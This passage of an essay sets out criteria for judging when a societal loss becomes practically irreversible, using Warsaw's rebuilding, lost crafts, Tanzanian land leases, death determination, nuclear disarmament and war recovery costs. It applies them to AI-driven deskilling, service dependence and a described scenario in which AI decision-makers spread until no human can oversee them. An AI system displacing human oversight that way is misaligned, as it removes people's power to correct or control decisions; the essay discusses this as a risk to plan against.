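# Criteria for judging when a societal loss has become practically irreversible

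## Loss, restoration and the baseline they are measured against

A society's loss of a building, skill, institution or power is *costly but recoverable* when repair is slow or expensive but likely within a stated period. It is *practically irreversible* when people could repair it in principle but very probably will not do so in that time. The size of the damage is a poor guide to whether a loss will prove recoverable. German forces destroyed about 85 per cent of historic Warsaw in the Second World War, and Poles rebuilt it between 1945 and 1966, as several contributors recount in *The challenges of World Heritage recovery*, a conference volume edited by Marcinkowska and Zalasińska (2019). In Britain, the making of paper moulds and deckles, the mahogany frames in which papermakers form sheets by hand, stopped in 2017 with the death of Ron Macdonald, who was the last member of the profession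 in the country, according to the BBC's *The traditional crafts in danger of dying out*.

The craft survived in Belgium, where Macdonald's former apprentice, Serge Pirard, was still making moulds when the BBC wrote about the trade. Crafts have also returned after being declared extinct. The Heritage Crafts Association, which keeps a "Red List" of endangered British crafts, counted four as extinct within the last generation in HCA (2019), but it had removed sieve and riddle making from that count because makers had revived it since 2017. Britain's loss of mould making is therefore national and reversible in principle, though nobody in Britain had reversed it by 2019.

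### Plans that count on recovery

The distinction matters for artificial intelligence because much of the planning for harm from AI relies on resilience, roughly a society's capacity to absorb damage and recover. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue for such planning in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. As the cost of training a capable system falls, they argue, governments will find it harder to control who builds one, so societies should also work on reducing the harm that a capability does once it has spread. They divide the means into avoidance (making harmful use harder), defence (stopping harmful use from doing its first damage) and remedy (limiting the later effects of that damage). Their remedies include rerunning a manipulated election, repairing an attacked power grid under a plan made in advance, and removing a harmful AI decision-maker from a critical post.

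Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to keep running a cycle of assessing risks, choosing responses, implementing them and measuring the results. This cycle can correct a bad first response as long as the damage is still repairable in the second round. But they warn that some risks may be path-dependent and do permanent damage if a harmful process runs unchecked "even temporarily". Their example is a labour-market shock that causes mass dissatisfaction and instability, which would be harder to deal with than the early stages of automation. They do not say how to recognise such a risk in advance.

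Later work relies on recovery in a similar way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sorts resilience measures into those that resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it or adapt to the next one, and says recovery measures "help restore normal function". Its examples include stockpiles of vaccines, offline backups of computer systems and reskilling programmes for displaced workers. All of these depend on something that survived the shock, such as a copy of the data or people who can still teach. The report finds little concrete evidence that most resilience measures work in an AI context. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the ability of institutions to recover from disruption among its goals, which suggests that this ability should not be taken for granted.

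*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) is more guarded. It treats incidents that are impossible to recover from as a separate category and describes the purpose of resilience as keeping incidents below that threshold. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) adds the condition that societies should develop the capacity to recover before the crisis. If nobody will repair a loss, a plan that relies on remedy offers no second chance, so the effort should go into prevention.

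### Three baselines

A loss is a shortfall in something people value, and restoration is the closing of that shortfall. Both need a *baseline*, a state or trend to measure them against. Three obvious candidates are the level before the loss, the trend before the loss, and the path events would have taken without the loss (the counterfactual).

A hypothetical town of 100,000 people is growing by 2,000 a year when a flood cuts its population to 60,000. It then grows by 2,750 a year and has 115,000 inhabitants twenty years after the flood. Similar towns that escaped the flood keep growing by 2,000 a year for five years, then stop because the industry that supported the region closes. The best estimate of what the town's population would have been without the flood is therefore 110,000.

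| Baseline | Its value 20 years after the flood | The town, at 115,000 | Time the town needs to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level before the loss | 100,000 | passes | about 15 years |
| Trend before the loss | 140,000 | fails | about 53 years |
| What would have happened without the loss | 110,000 | passes | about 18 years |

Recovery takes so long in the middle row because the old trend keeps rising. The town starts 40,000 people below it and grows by 2,750 a year while the trend rises by 2,000, so the gap closes by only 750 a year. Someone who had set thirty years as the relevant period would call the flood damaging but recoverable on two of these baselines and practically irreversible on the trend, even though the facts about the town are the same in each case.

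The level before the loss is the easiest baseline to establish, because records of it usually exist, but it leaves out any growth that the loss cut off. Projecting the earlier trend includes that growth, but requires assuming it would have continued, which in this town it would not have. Only the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the loss, isolates the effect of the loss. Nobody can observe it, so researchers must estimate it from places or groups that escaped the loss, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on how comparable they are.

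The trend before a disruption can also be downward. British crab fishers began replacing willow ("withy") pots with wire and plastic traps in the last century, and the BBC cites a Heritage Crafts Association estimate that fewer than ten people now make withy pots professionally. The coronavirus lockdowns later interrupted the courses that teach the skill. Measuring the effect of the lockdowns against the craft's heyday would wrongly attribute to them decades of decline that the newer traps had already caused.

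What is counted matters as much as the baseline. Warsaw had 1.3 million inhabitants in 1939. Dąbrówka Lipska, a conservation expert writing in Marcinkowska and Zalasińska's volume, gives 378,000 for May 1945 and 540,000 for the end of 1946, with about 7,000 people arriving each month that year. By headcount, the loss was clearly being reversed. But the 1939 figure included the largest Jewish community in Europe, which the occupiers murdered, and newcomers could fill the city without restoring that community. In the same volume, the conservation theorist Bogusław Szmygin distinguishes the "recovery" of communities from the "reconstruction" of things, and warns that conservators, who are trained for reconstruction, have no special competence in managing the social process.

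Returning to the old level is not always desirable. Rohit Jigyasu, who studies heritage after disasters, points out in his chapter that a town rebuilt exactly as it stood before an earthquake has the same weaknesses that brought it down. People can use a baseline to measure how far restoration has gone, but they must decide separately whether to restore fully. They should also record the baseline early, because each generation tends to see the conditions it first knew as normal.

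### The original and what it did

Fixing a baseline does not determine what has to return. The criterion may require the lost thing itself or only *functional restoration*, the recovery of what the thing did. Warsaw's Old Town is largely a functional restoration, though it is often cited as a city brought back.

Krzysztof Pawłowski, who helped clear the rubble as a ten-year-old and later presented the Old Town's candidacy for the World Heritage List, rejects the idea that the builders made a one-to-one copy. They had detailed pre-war surveys from the Warsaw University of Technology, and they reused surviving cellars, ground floors and fragments of wall. But they left out nineteenth- and early twentieth-century additions that they thought had deformed the historical layout, and exposed older Gothic and Renaissance remains instead. Their baseline was therefore a selective version of the town's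 past, not the town as it stood in August 1939. By then the Old Town had become a largely peripheral and impoverished district. The planners designed the new one as a residential quarter with its own services, and a new road with a tunnel relieved it of through traffic. It may well have been a better place to live than the one the war destroyed.

The experts who assessed the rebuilt centre had trouble saying what it was. ICOMOS, which advises UNESCO's World Heritage Committee on cultural sites, described it as "identical with the original" but conceded in the same opinion that the test of authenticity could not be strictly applied. It attributed the site's authenticity to the rebuilding of 1945 to 1966. Pawłowski took a similar view. When committee members asked whether Poland would have proposed the Old Town if it had never been destroyed, he said no. The Committee listed the site in 1980,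 and participants still disagree about whether it then barred further reconstructed sites. Christina Cameron, a former chair of the Committee, cites its report as ruling them out, while Pawłowski recalls that the Committee's bureau proposed such a bar and the full Committee rejected it.

In 2005 the World Heritage Committee also listed the area around the rebuilt bridge at Mostar in Bosnia and Herzegovina. The original bridge was destroyed in 1993. People can cross the river again, but Léon Pressouyre, who chaired the scientific committee for the rebuilding, thought the new structure was "no longer an Ottoman bridge" and doubted that it was authentic even as a symbol.

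Crafts raise the same problem. Most of the old iron and brass moulds for clay tobacco pipes are now in museums, so the ceramic artist Heather Coleman taught herself to make pipes with plaster moulds. The pipes exist again, but Coleman told the BBC that she does not teach the fine details of her method, because that would preserve "a 21st Century version of an old craft". At the Ise shrines in Japan, by contrast, builders replace the whole structure every twenty years and so pass the traditional techniques to the next generation. Replacing the timber does no harm there, because the practice is what is worth keeping.

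The philosopher Robert Elliot argued in *Faking Nature* (1982) that something is missing even from a perfect copy. He imagines a company that wants to mine sand dunes for rutile, a titanium ore, and promises to restore the dunes afterwards. The company relies on what Elliot calls the restoration thesis, that creating something of equal value later makes up for the destruction. Elliot assumes for the sake of argument that the engineers reproduce the dunes in every detail. They can then argue that two landscapes alike in every respect must be equal in value.

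Elliot replies that this reasoning assumes the point in dispute, that only a thing's present features can give it value. If someone promised you a Vermeer for your birthday and gave you an exact replica of one that had been destroyed, you would be disappointed even though the two look the same, because part of what you wanted was a painting with a particular origin. If a thief secretly swapped a real Vermeer for the replica, the owner would lose something without noticing. On this view, wild places owe part of their value to an unbroken causal link with a past that people did not shape. Replanting cannot restore that link once mining has broken it.

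Elliot's claim is narrower than it first appears, since he allows that a restored forest is worth incomparably more than a plastic one and that other considerations may still justify the mine. Critics have disputed his comparison with art. Light (1998), in *Restoration of Art and Restoration of Nature*, rejects the forgery analogy and finds grounds in Elliot's paper for judging two forms of restoration separately, one of which Light calls malicious. The motive seems to matter, because Elliot's mining company offers restoration as a reason to permit the damage, whereas no one destroyed Warsaw's Old Town on the promise of rebuilding it.

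Warsaw also shows that people can value a copy for its own origin. The World Heritage text reproduced in Zabytek.pl's *Historic Centre of Warsaw* credits the rebuilding to the determination of the inhabitants and the support of the whole nation. Pawłowski still denies that a reconstruction is fully equivalent to what it replaces, and Elliot agrees.

Functional restoration is a more workable standard than the return of the original, so long as one also records what the copy lacks. If restoration required the original, almost any loss of a thing valued for its history would be *strictly irreversible*, beyond repair by any known means at any price. Rebuilt Warsaw would then be classed with a city left in ruins, and the classification would be useless for making decisions. Functional restoration is close to the standard in *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025), which treats people as resilient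 if they can adjust to a disruption and return to "effective functioning" without giving up the purposes and values that matter most to them.

### Three losses that AI may cause

These distinctions apply to three possible losses. Professionals who hand a task to AI for long enough may lose the ability to do it themselves (*deskilling*). An organisation may become unable to run a service without AI because the staff and procedures that once ran it have gone. People may also lose collective control over decisions. Bernardi and colleagues describe a scenario in which institutions adopt AI decision-makers because the AI seems more efficient, until AI alone makes high-stakes decisions on a large scale and no human can oversee them.

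In each case, whether there is a loss depends largely on how one describes the function. If AI reads scans as well as radiologists used to, patients lose nothing while the system works, and a measure of output will show no loss. The shortfall in radiologists' own skill appears only when the system fails or someone has to check it. The function at stake is the ability to read scans unaided, and the baseline should be an estimate of how good radiologists would have been without the AI.

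A service has to pass a similar test with the AI switched off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* recommends that organisations keep workable ways of continuing when AI-dependent systems become unavailable or unsafe. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* gives another reason to keep them, which is that decision-makers facing a dangerous system are more likely to restrict or shut down critical infrastructure if society can survive the harm this causes.

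Elliot's argument applies most strongly to collective control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines collective autonomy as a group's effective capacity to form and act on shared beliefs, values and goals, free from undue outside influence and with meaningful options available. If an AI system made exactly the decisions a public would have made for itself, the public would still not be in control, because control depends on where the decisions come from. Restoration would therefore require the people concerned to regain the power to decide, including the power to decide badly, and good outcomes alone would not count even as functional restoration.

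## Cannot be reversed and will not be reversed

The definition of a practically irreversible loss makes two claims, that people could repair the loss and that they very probably will not. Both are less clear than they look. In one sense nobody can reverse anything, because time runs one way. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives the example of someone who plays tennis one afternoon instead of working and can never have those hours back. In another sense people could in principle undo the effects of nearly any change, given enough time, energy and money. Auke Pols and Henny Romijn set out this puzzle in 2017. For the second sense they cite Humphrey (2001), *Three Conceptions of Irreversibility and Environmental Ethics*, which they regard as a rare treatment of the subject in ethics.

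If every loss is irreversible, or none is, the word cannot help anyone decide which losses to prevent. In *Irreversible Loss*, Spiekermann (2022) addresses the objection that the notion is therefore empty and offers a conception meant to avoid this problem.

As Sunstein notes, whether an act is irreversible depends on how one describes it. If a government builds a highway in upstate New York in May, nobody can use that land for anything else that month, but a later government can remove the road. People who want the land restored want a condition or function to return, not the lost month, and only some conditions can return. Describing the loss this way resolves much of the first half of the puzzle. The second half is harder, because "enough time and money" does not specify whose time and money.

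### Duration, cost and substitutes

Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, defines reversibility as the ability to keep a system working and to get it working again. Reversibility comes in degrees, from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as the absolute end of the scale. Verbruggen places a change on this scale by how long its effects last, what it costs to revoke, and whether anything can substitute for what was lost. Pols and Romijn turn these variables into conditions, calling a change irreversible when its effects are long-lasting, people can undo it only with difficulty or at high cost, and it removes something for which they have no good substitute.

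Before measuring the cost of reversing a loss, one has to know whether people would accept a substitute. Verbruggen holds that this depends on how much weight they give to a thing's identity and how much to its function, and measures the cost of revoking only with that answer taken as given. In Pols and Romijn's examples, a new pair of escargot tongs makes up for a broken pair, but a community may refuse a newly planted grove in place of a sacred one, or a new burial ground in place of its ancestors' graves. The cost of reversal is the cost of the replacement if people accept one, but if they will accept only the original, there may be no price at which anyone can supply it, which was Elliot's point about the restored dunes.

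Compensating for a loss does not reverse it. A community that gives up formal land rights in return for a school and a hospital may be better off on balance, and Pols and Romijn think such a trade can be acceptable if the benefits last as long as the loss. But the community still has no land rights, so it would be a mistake for an official to record the hospital as a reversal.

An assessor can use the three conditions to decide what to measure, but they don't include thresholds for time or expense. Forty years, for example, is a short time in the life of a forest but longer than most careers.

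### Reversible for someone

Pols and Romijn set these thresholds by treating reversibility as relational, meaning that it depends on the capacities, values and resources of the people a change affects. For a farming community whose soil is eroding quickly, the loss is reversible only if they can get fertile soil back within a period that is useful to them. It isn't enough that the process is physically reversible, or that the damage would be brief on a geological timescale. On this view, few changes are completely reversible or completely irreversible, but there may be points at which reversal suddenly becomes much harder. One is when individuals can no longer repair the damage and the community has to step in. Another is when the community can't repair it either, though a national government or an international organisation might still be able to.

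One loss can therefore make other losses harder to reverse without changing them. Suppose a village has savings of $10,000 and could reopen a collapsed well for $6,000. If a bad harvest then costs it $5,000, it can no longer afford the repair, although the damage and the repair bill have not changed. Pols and Romijn describe this as a fall in the threshold for what counts as a high cost. They connect it with resilience, since a community that has lost the capacity to recover from one harm is more exposed to the next. An assessor who considers each loss separately will miss this effect.

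Their main evidence comes from two projects in Tanzania, where European companies leased land to grow jatropha, an oilseed shrub, for biofuel. In Kisarawe District, where about 80 per cent of some 3,000 households lived mainly from farming poor land, the British company Sun Biofuels took a 99-year lease for a plantation of nearly 2,000 hectares. It destroyed a swamp that had given villagers water in the dry months. People who used to walk 15 to 30 minutes for water now walked up to ten kilometres. The company also enclosed an ancient graveyard and kept the public out for some years. Plantation wages were too low to replace the food that families had grown, and people could not work there full-time and also farm their own land.

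The company went bankrupt five years after starting the plantation, but the villagers could not return to their old way of life because they no longer had the land or water for it. A new investor announced a livestock ranch. By then the central government had arranged some compensation, after it emerged that the district government had falsified papers showing the villagers' consent, but it could not undo the transfer of the land.

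In Kilwa, a more remote coastal area, the Dutch company Bioshape persuaded villagers to give up about 34,500 hectares. It paid $12 a hectare for a 99-year lease, and the district government kept 60 per cent of the money. The villagers did not know that the land would pass permanently to the central government when the lease ended. Bioshape also went bankrupt. Tanzania had no legal procedure for returning such land to a village, and volunteer lawyers for a land rights organisation had spent several years in the High Court without success.

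The investors could easily recover from the same events. Sun's parent company could absorb its losses, a Dutch bankruptcy procedure released Bioshape's wealthy owners from their debts, and the foreign managers found other jobs. This contrast is good support for the relational view, because an observer could not tell from the projects alone that they were a passing setback for one party and a lasting one for the other.

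The cases carry less weight as evidence of how often this happens, because Pols and Romijn chose them for being short-lived investments with lasting effects. They worked mostly from other people's reports, though one of them also made three visits to conduct interviews and observe. They concede that their scoring of each harm is partly subjective. They also judge reversibility chiefly by what the affected community can do for itself. That is reasonable for assessing how badly the villagers have suffered, but judging whether anyone will ever repair the loss also requires considering people with more money and power, and what they are likely to do.

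### "Permanent" and "irreversible" in medicine

Doctors face the difference between "cannot be reversed" and "will not be reversed" when they declare a patient dead. American law generally requires an *irreversible* end to circulation and breathing, or to all the functions of the brain. In one form of organ donation, doctors withdraw life support as the patient wished, wait for circulation to stop, and declare death two to ten minutes later, depending on the hospital and the country. Surgeons then remove the organs. When death is declared, resuscitation might still restart circulation in some patients, but nobody will try it because the patient or the family has declined it.

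James Bernat, an American neurologist, distinguishes irreversible from permanent loss of function in *How the distinction between "irreversible" and "permanent" illuminates circulatory-respiratory death determination* (2010). A function has stopped irreversibly if it *cannot* come back, and permanently if it *will not*. *The Concept of Death and Deceased Organ Donation* (Delmonico, 2010) defines an irreversible loss as one that no known technology can repair, whatever anyone intends, and a permanent loss as one where the function will not return by itself and nobody will restore it. Permanence therefore depends on people's intentions and actions. Every irreversible loss is permanent, but a permanent loss may still be reversible. Bernat defends doctors who test only for permanence by arguing that it is a "perfect surrogate indicator" of irreversibility, because once circulation has stopped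 and nobody will restart it, the damage soon becomes impossible to repair.

Social losses divide along the same line. Nobody can bring back the people whom the occupiers of Warsaw murdered, so that loss is strictly irreversible. Kisarawe's losses could mostly be reversed. The villagers could not afford to dig out the swamp again, but someone with earth-moving machinery could do it, and Tanzania's legislators could create a procedure for returning land. Serge Pirard in Belgium could teach a British trainee to make paper moulds. In these three cases, people have the means to reverse the loss but have not used them. High costs and long delays generally also make it less likely that anyone will act. Loss of knowledge comes closer to making restoration impossible, though Heather Coleman taught herself to make clay pipes.

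Bernat's defence does not carry over to social losses, however. In a body without circulation, a loss that will not be reversed soon becomes one that cannot be, which confirms the doctor's forecast. A legislature can amend a land law next year or in two hundred years. A forecast that nobody will reverse a social loss may hold for decades and then fail, as it did when craftspeople revived sieve and riddle making after it had been listed as an extinct British craft. Anyone who calls a social loss permanent in Bernat's sense is predicting human conduct and ought to give the prediction a period and a degree of confidence.

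### Whether the label excuses inaction

Bernat's critics object that "will not" describes a choice. *Donation after cardiocirculatory death* (Joffe, Carcillo and colleagues, 2011) repeats an example from the philosopher Don Marquis. A doctor called Fred is standing beside Joe, a rival, when Joe's heart stops. Fred could save him but does nothing. If a permanent loss of circulation counts as an irreversible one, Joe was dead as soon as he collapsed. Nobody has a duty to resuscitate a corpse, so it would follow that Fred did no wrong, which is plainly mistaken.

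Marquis also compares "reversible" with "fragile". Both words describe what would happen to a thing in the right circumstances, and china is still fragile even if it would be wrong to smash it. Joffe and colleagues add that, on the permanence standard, patients in the same physical state count as dead or alive depending on what the people around them have decided. They ask whether a drowning man is already dead because no one will swim out to him. *Death, unity, and the brain*, a paper on the definition of death, similarly objects that the standard becomes self-fulfilling when nobody intervenes.

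Suppose a government could return land to a village but prefers not to. Its officials say the loss is irreversible because there is no plan to return the land, and then say there is no plan because the loss is irreversible. Parent and Turi (2020), in *Death's Troubled Relationship With the Law*, acknowledge a similar circle in medicine, where doctors might say that a patient is dead because treatment won't help and that treatment won't help because the patient is dead. In a review of environmental research, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025) likewise observe that "irreversible" may amount to a decision by those involved that the effects are too costly to reverse.

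The objection defeats the use of "practically irreversible" as an excuse, but it is much weaker against the label's use as a forecast. Joffe and colleagues accuse doctors of presenting a prognosis (this patient will die) as a diagnosis (this patient is dead), whereas "practically irreversible" is a prognosis from the start. The drowning man is alive, but his family would still be right to expect him to die if they knew nobody on the beach would help. Similarly, Kisarawe's villagers have to plan around their government's likely conduct, whether or not it is defensible.

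The government is in Fred's position. It cannot treat its own refusal as a fixed fact, because the refusal is the thing under discussion. A party that can restore something should not be allowed to cite its own unwillingness as evidence that the loss cannot be reversed. Parent and Turi would accept a permanence standard in medicine only where doctors can justify not intervening by what the intervention would have achieved. Doctors would also have to apply the same criteria to every patient, since biased doctors might otherwise give up on some patients too early. Both conditions make sense for public decisions. An official who says that restoration is not worth attempting should have to say what an attempt would probably produce, and show that richer or better connected communities would get the same answer.

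Many losses are probably of the "will not" kind. Pols and Romijn, following the political theorist Iris Marion Young, observe that in an unjust system the people with most to gain from change usually lack the power to bring it about, while those with the power benefit from leaving things alone. A loss can then last indefinitely even though repairing it would take fairly few resources.

### Lost flexibility and distinctive loss

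Whether a loss will last and why that matters are separate questions. A wisdom tooth never grows back, as Sunstein points out, but nobody thinks wisdom teeth need special precautions. He finds two concerns behind environmentalists' use of the word "irreversible".

One kind of irreversibility is the loss of flexibility, an idea from economics. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked in 1974 whether the authorities should preserve a redwood forest or open it to clear-cutting when they do not yet know the value of either choice. They can still log a preserved forest later, but they cannot undo the clear-cutting. It is therefore worth giving something up to keep the choice open until they know more, and economists call the value of keeping it open option value. Sunstein calls the extra amount a society should pay to keep such choices open an "irreversibility premium".

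The second conception of irreversibility comes from ethics. People who mourn the extinction of tigers mean that the loss is large, but also that tigers are unlike anything anyone could offer in exchange. Sunstein argues that such goods are qualitatively distinctive, though not infinitely valuable, and that people misdescribe them when they measure them against everything else on a single scale of money. On this view, decision-makers should keep in mind what kind of thing they would be giving up, but no particular level of precaution follows.

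Kisarawe had losses of both sorts. The villagers valued the swamp mainly for its water, which a nearby well might have supplied. The graveyard was distinctive, and another plot would not have replaced it. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) adds that some losses are irreparable because the available remedies are not enough, and that outsiders may never know whether they are enough. This is a reason to ask the people affected what substitute they would accept before calculating its cost.

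Precautions also use up resources that nobody can recover, which complicates the flexibility argument. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions uses capital that can't be recovered, and may lead a country to rely more on nuclear power, which has its own risks of lasting harm. Sunstein thinks the likely damage from climate change justifies cutting emissions anyway, but argues that one has to compare the irreversible losses on all sides. The same would apply to a hospital that pays radiologists to keep reading scans unaided in case its AI system fails, because the hospital will not get that money back if the system never fails.

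### What a definition has to name

Researchers often don't define what they mean by irreversible. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, searched three databases, read 996 articles in full and found 91 in which reversibility or irreversibility played a substantial part. Of these, 74.7 per cent defined neither term, although more than half used one of them as a key criterion or category. Some authors meant that no reversal was possible at all, as with extinction, while others meant that none was possible on a scale that matters to people. Another 319 articles used the words only in passing, and 38.1 per cent of those used them as part of a warning.

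The review covers English-language natural science and leaves out work centred on human well-being, so it doesn't provide direct evidence about research on skills or institutions. The idea of irreversibility does not seem better developed in other fields. Pols and Romijn find it underdeveloped in ethics, and *Approaching Irreversibility in Global Nuclear Politics* describes it as one of the least-studied concepts in the literature on disarmament and arms control.

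A loss is practically irreversible when a specific thing or function, lost to a specific group, could in principle return, but the people or institutions able to restore it are very unlikely to do so within a stated period. An assessor therefore has to specify what was lost, who lost it, who could restore it, and the period. The table gives these for three losses, with periods chosen only for illustration.

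| | Water in Kisarawe | Paper moulds in Britain | Reading scans without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is lost | A dry-season water source within half an hour's walk | The making of moulds and deckles in the country | Radiologists' unaided skill |
| For whom | The villagers | British papermakers | Patients, and staff who must check the AI |
| By whom it could be restored | The landholder, the government or a donor | A trainee willing to learn in Belgium, and a funder | Teaching hospitals and professional bodies |
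| Within what period | 10 years | 30 years | 15 years |

Changing any of these entries can change the verdict. If the group is papermakers everywhere, the craft is not lost while Pirard or anyone else still practises it. If only the villagers count as possible restorers, the water source cannot be recovered, but if a donor with an excavator also counts, recovery might just be expensive. Stretching the period to several centuries would make nearly every loss look recoverable.

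The third entry should also record whether those who might restore what was lost lack the means or the will. Money and training can help a hospital that wants to rebuild its radiologists' skills but cannot afford to, though they will do little if the hospital could afford it and sees no reason to.

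## The cost of reversal relative to available resources

When a hospital's managers say they cannot afford to retrain their radiologists, they are comparing the cost of the training with the money they have to spend. In the example of the village well, a bad harvest made the repair unaffordable even though its price stayed the same.

The first criterion compares the *reversal cost*, which is everything people must give up to restore what they lost, with what the restorers can put towards the work each year. If the reversal cost is C, the restorers' annual income is Y, and the share of income they can divert is s, then the criterion is the ratio C/(sY), the number of years the work would take if nothing else changed.

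### Years of effort

Suppose restoration would cost a country twice its annual income (C = 2Y), and its people can divert 5 per cent of their income to the work each year (sY = 0.05Y). Restoration would then take 40 years.

Growth shortens this. If income grows at a rate g and the share stays the same, the yearly payments are sY, then sY(1 + g), then sY(1 + g)², and so on. After T years they add up to

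sY × ((1 + g)^T − 1) / g

Setting this sum equal to C and solving for T gives

T = ln(1 + gC/(sY)) / ln(1 + g)

T is about 27 years at 3 per cent growth and about 17 years at 10 per cent growth. The table gives the same calculation for other shares, assuming each time that the loss costs twice annual income to reverse.

| Share of income diverted | No growth | 3% growth | 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
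| 2% | 100 years | 47 years | 25 years |
| 5% | 40 years | 27 years | 17 years |
| 10% | 20 years | 16 years | 12 years |

The share of income spent on restoration is the easiest of these numbers to manipulate. A poor country cannot raise it very far because people have to eat, but below that ceiling the share is a political choice. A government that spends 1 per cent of a stagnant income on the work can truthfully say that it will take two hundred years, but that estimate depends on the share the government chose. An assessor should therefore calculate T twice, once for the share the restorers intend to spend and once for the largest share they could bear.

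Borrowing lets people restore first and pay later, but it has limits. At 4 per cent interest, a loan of twice a country's annual income costs 8 per cent of that income in the first year. A country that can spare only 5 per cent and isn't growing would never pay it off. If its income grew by 3 per cent a year, it would pay off the loan after about 53 years, although what it restored would have been in use for most of that time.

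### When growth does not help

The formula keeps C constant while income rises, which is often wrong. Much of the cost of rebuilding a town or retraining a profession is wages, which tend to rise with national income. If the price of the remaining work rises at the same rate as income, each year's payment buys the same fraction of the job, and the restorers in the example need 40 years however fast their income grows.

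If the price of restoration rises faster than income, the work takes longer and may never be finished, so a loss can become practically irreversible without any further damage. If income grows at 3 per cent a year and the price at 5 per cent, restoration takes about 75 years. If income is flat and the price rises by 3 per cent a year, the restorers will never complete more than about 86 per cent of the work, however long they keep paying.

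Growth also does little when money cannot buy what is missing. Money can hire available teachers, but it cannot shorten a ten-year apprenticeship to one year or secure the consent of an army that controls the site. In such cases C has no meaningful price until someone has supplied the missing thing, so a low ratio of cost to income does not show that the loss can be reversed.

### Too poor, not worth it, or someone else's bill

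People may call a loss "too expensive" to repair for at least three reasons. They may be unable to afford the work because the time needed to pay for it, T, is longer than the period they care about. They may be able to afford it but judge that the result would be worth less than the cost. Or the work may be affordable and worthwhile, but whoever would have to pay for it would gain nothing from it.

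Under Britain's Marine Insurance Act 1906, a damaged ship is a *constructive total loss* if repairing it would cost more than the repaired ship would be worth. A ship that needs £12 million of repairs and would be worth £10 million afterwards meets this test, however rich its owner is. The owner may then abandon the ship to the insurer and claim as if it had sunk, or keep it and claim for partial damage. The owner may still repair the ship, but the law no longer treats repair as the expected outcome.

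The test works well for ships because they have a market price and an owner can usually buy another. It works badly for things that people value for reasons other than their market price. An insurer who compared the cost of rebuilding Warsaw's Old Town with the likely rents would very probably have written it off.

International law sets a stricter test for a state that caused the loss. Article 35 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, requires a state that has committed a wrongful act to restore the situation that existed before the act. The state is excused from this duty if restitution is materially impossible, or if the burden would be "out of all proportion" to the benefit of restitution instead of compensation.

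A wrongdoing state, unlike a shipowner, may not give up just because repairs cost slightly more than they are worth. Under the Commission's commentary, the exception applies only when the disproportion is grave, and doubtful cases should be decided in favour of the injured state. Nor do legal or practical difficulties make restitution impossible under the commentary, even if the responsible state has to make special efforts to overcome them. The benefit to be weighed is what the victim would gain from having the thing itself back, not its value in money. A government that had wrongly taken an ancestral graveyard would find it difficult to plead disproportion by citing the plot's market price.

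Neither test covers cases where someone else would have to pay. Suppose a donor could dig a village a new pond for $50,000, and the villagers, who have no money, would gain $200,000 worth of water. The work is well worth its cost and the donor can easily afford it, but would get none of the water. The loss would look trivial to reverse if Y included the donor's income, and hopeless if it didn't. An assessor needs both figures to see how much depends on persuading the donor.

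### Raising the cost on purpose

Disarmament is a loss that people want to make hard to reverse. In *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*, Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo (2011) note that any disarmed state with enough will and resources could rearm, so no disarmament is irreversible if the word means that a thing cannot be undone. They therefore treat irreversibility as a scale of cost and difficulty, following Sunstein's view that the useful question is how much a reversal would cost.

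Their scale has five levels, each adding steps to the one before. The essential part of a warhead is its "pit", a core of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The entries in the right-hand column follow from what each level leaves intact.

| Level | Steps added | What a state would need to do to rearm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dismantle all warheads and stop producing material for weapons | Put the stored pits back into warheads |
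| 2 | Destroy the pits | Make new pits from material in stock |
| 3 | Destroy all stocks of weapons-usable uranium and plutonium, and monitor all nuclear facilities | Produce new material in existing plants, under inspectors' eyes |
| 4 | Eliminate the plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium | Rebuild those plants first |
| 5 | Eliminate all nuclear facilities, including power reactors | Rebuild a nuclear industry |

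Removing a facility raises the cost of rearming only if the state needs it. Closing an enrichment plant makes little difference to a state with a large stock of enriched uranium, and closing a pit factory makes little difference to one with hundreds of intact pits. Cliff and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary country that has 129 warheads and both a military and a civilian enrichment plant. If it closes only the military plant, it can still make weapons material in the civilian one by running the same process for longer. C should thus be the cost of the cheapest remaining route to rearmament.

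Some steps are much easier to take than to undo. Matthew Bunn, an American specialist in nuclear policy, has proposed disabling warheads by feeding steel wire into the hollow pit through its filling tube until the pit can no longer sustain a chain reaction. He thinks technicians could treat thousands of warheads in a few weeks. Reversing the step would mean taking each warhead apart, cutting open the pit and remaking it. By contrast, the "disablement" of North Korea's Yongbyon complex was meant to delay a restart by only about a year. A plant can also be disabled so thoroughly that building a new one is easier than repairing it, which Cliff and colleagues describe as writing the facility off.

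The order of work also matters. A state that disarms and changes its leaders a year later may still have its plants and stocks, because removing them takes longer than a year. Cliff and colleagues therefore recommend starting to remove both while the warhead reductions are still going on.

The scale ranks C but does not estimate the cost in money at any level, and it omits Y. A rich state at level four may therefore be closer to a bomb than a poor one at level two. The scale also excludes the intention to rearm, which a companion study covers, and knowledge of how to build weapons would outlast the plants for some time. Even so, the scale is a good model for other losses because an assessor can use it without money figures, by asking which steps restoration would take, in what order, and which of them are indispensable.

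### Ukraine and Gaza

War damage is one of the few kinds of loss for which officials publish an estimate of C. UN News' *Ukraine* (2026) reports that Ukraine's government, the World Bank, the European Commission and the United Nations put the country's recovery needs at almost $588 billion over ten years, nearly three times its estimated output for 2025. For Gaza, the final assessment by the World Bank, the European Union and the United Nations (2026) puts recovery needs at $71.4 billion. Gaza's output in 2022, the last full year before the war, was $2.7 billion, based on figures in UNCTAD's *Developments in the economy of the Occupied Palestinian Territory* (2025).

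| | Ukraine | Gaza |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery needs | $588 billion | $71.4 billion |
| Annual income | about $200 billion (2025) | $2.7 billion (2022) |
| Needs as a multiple of income | nearly 3 | about 26 |
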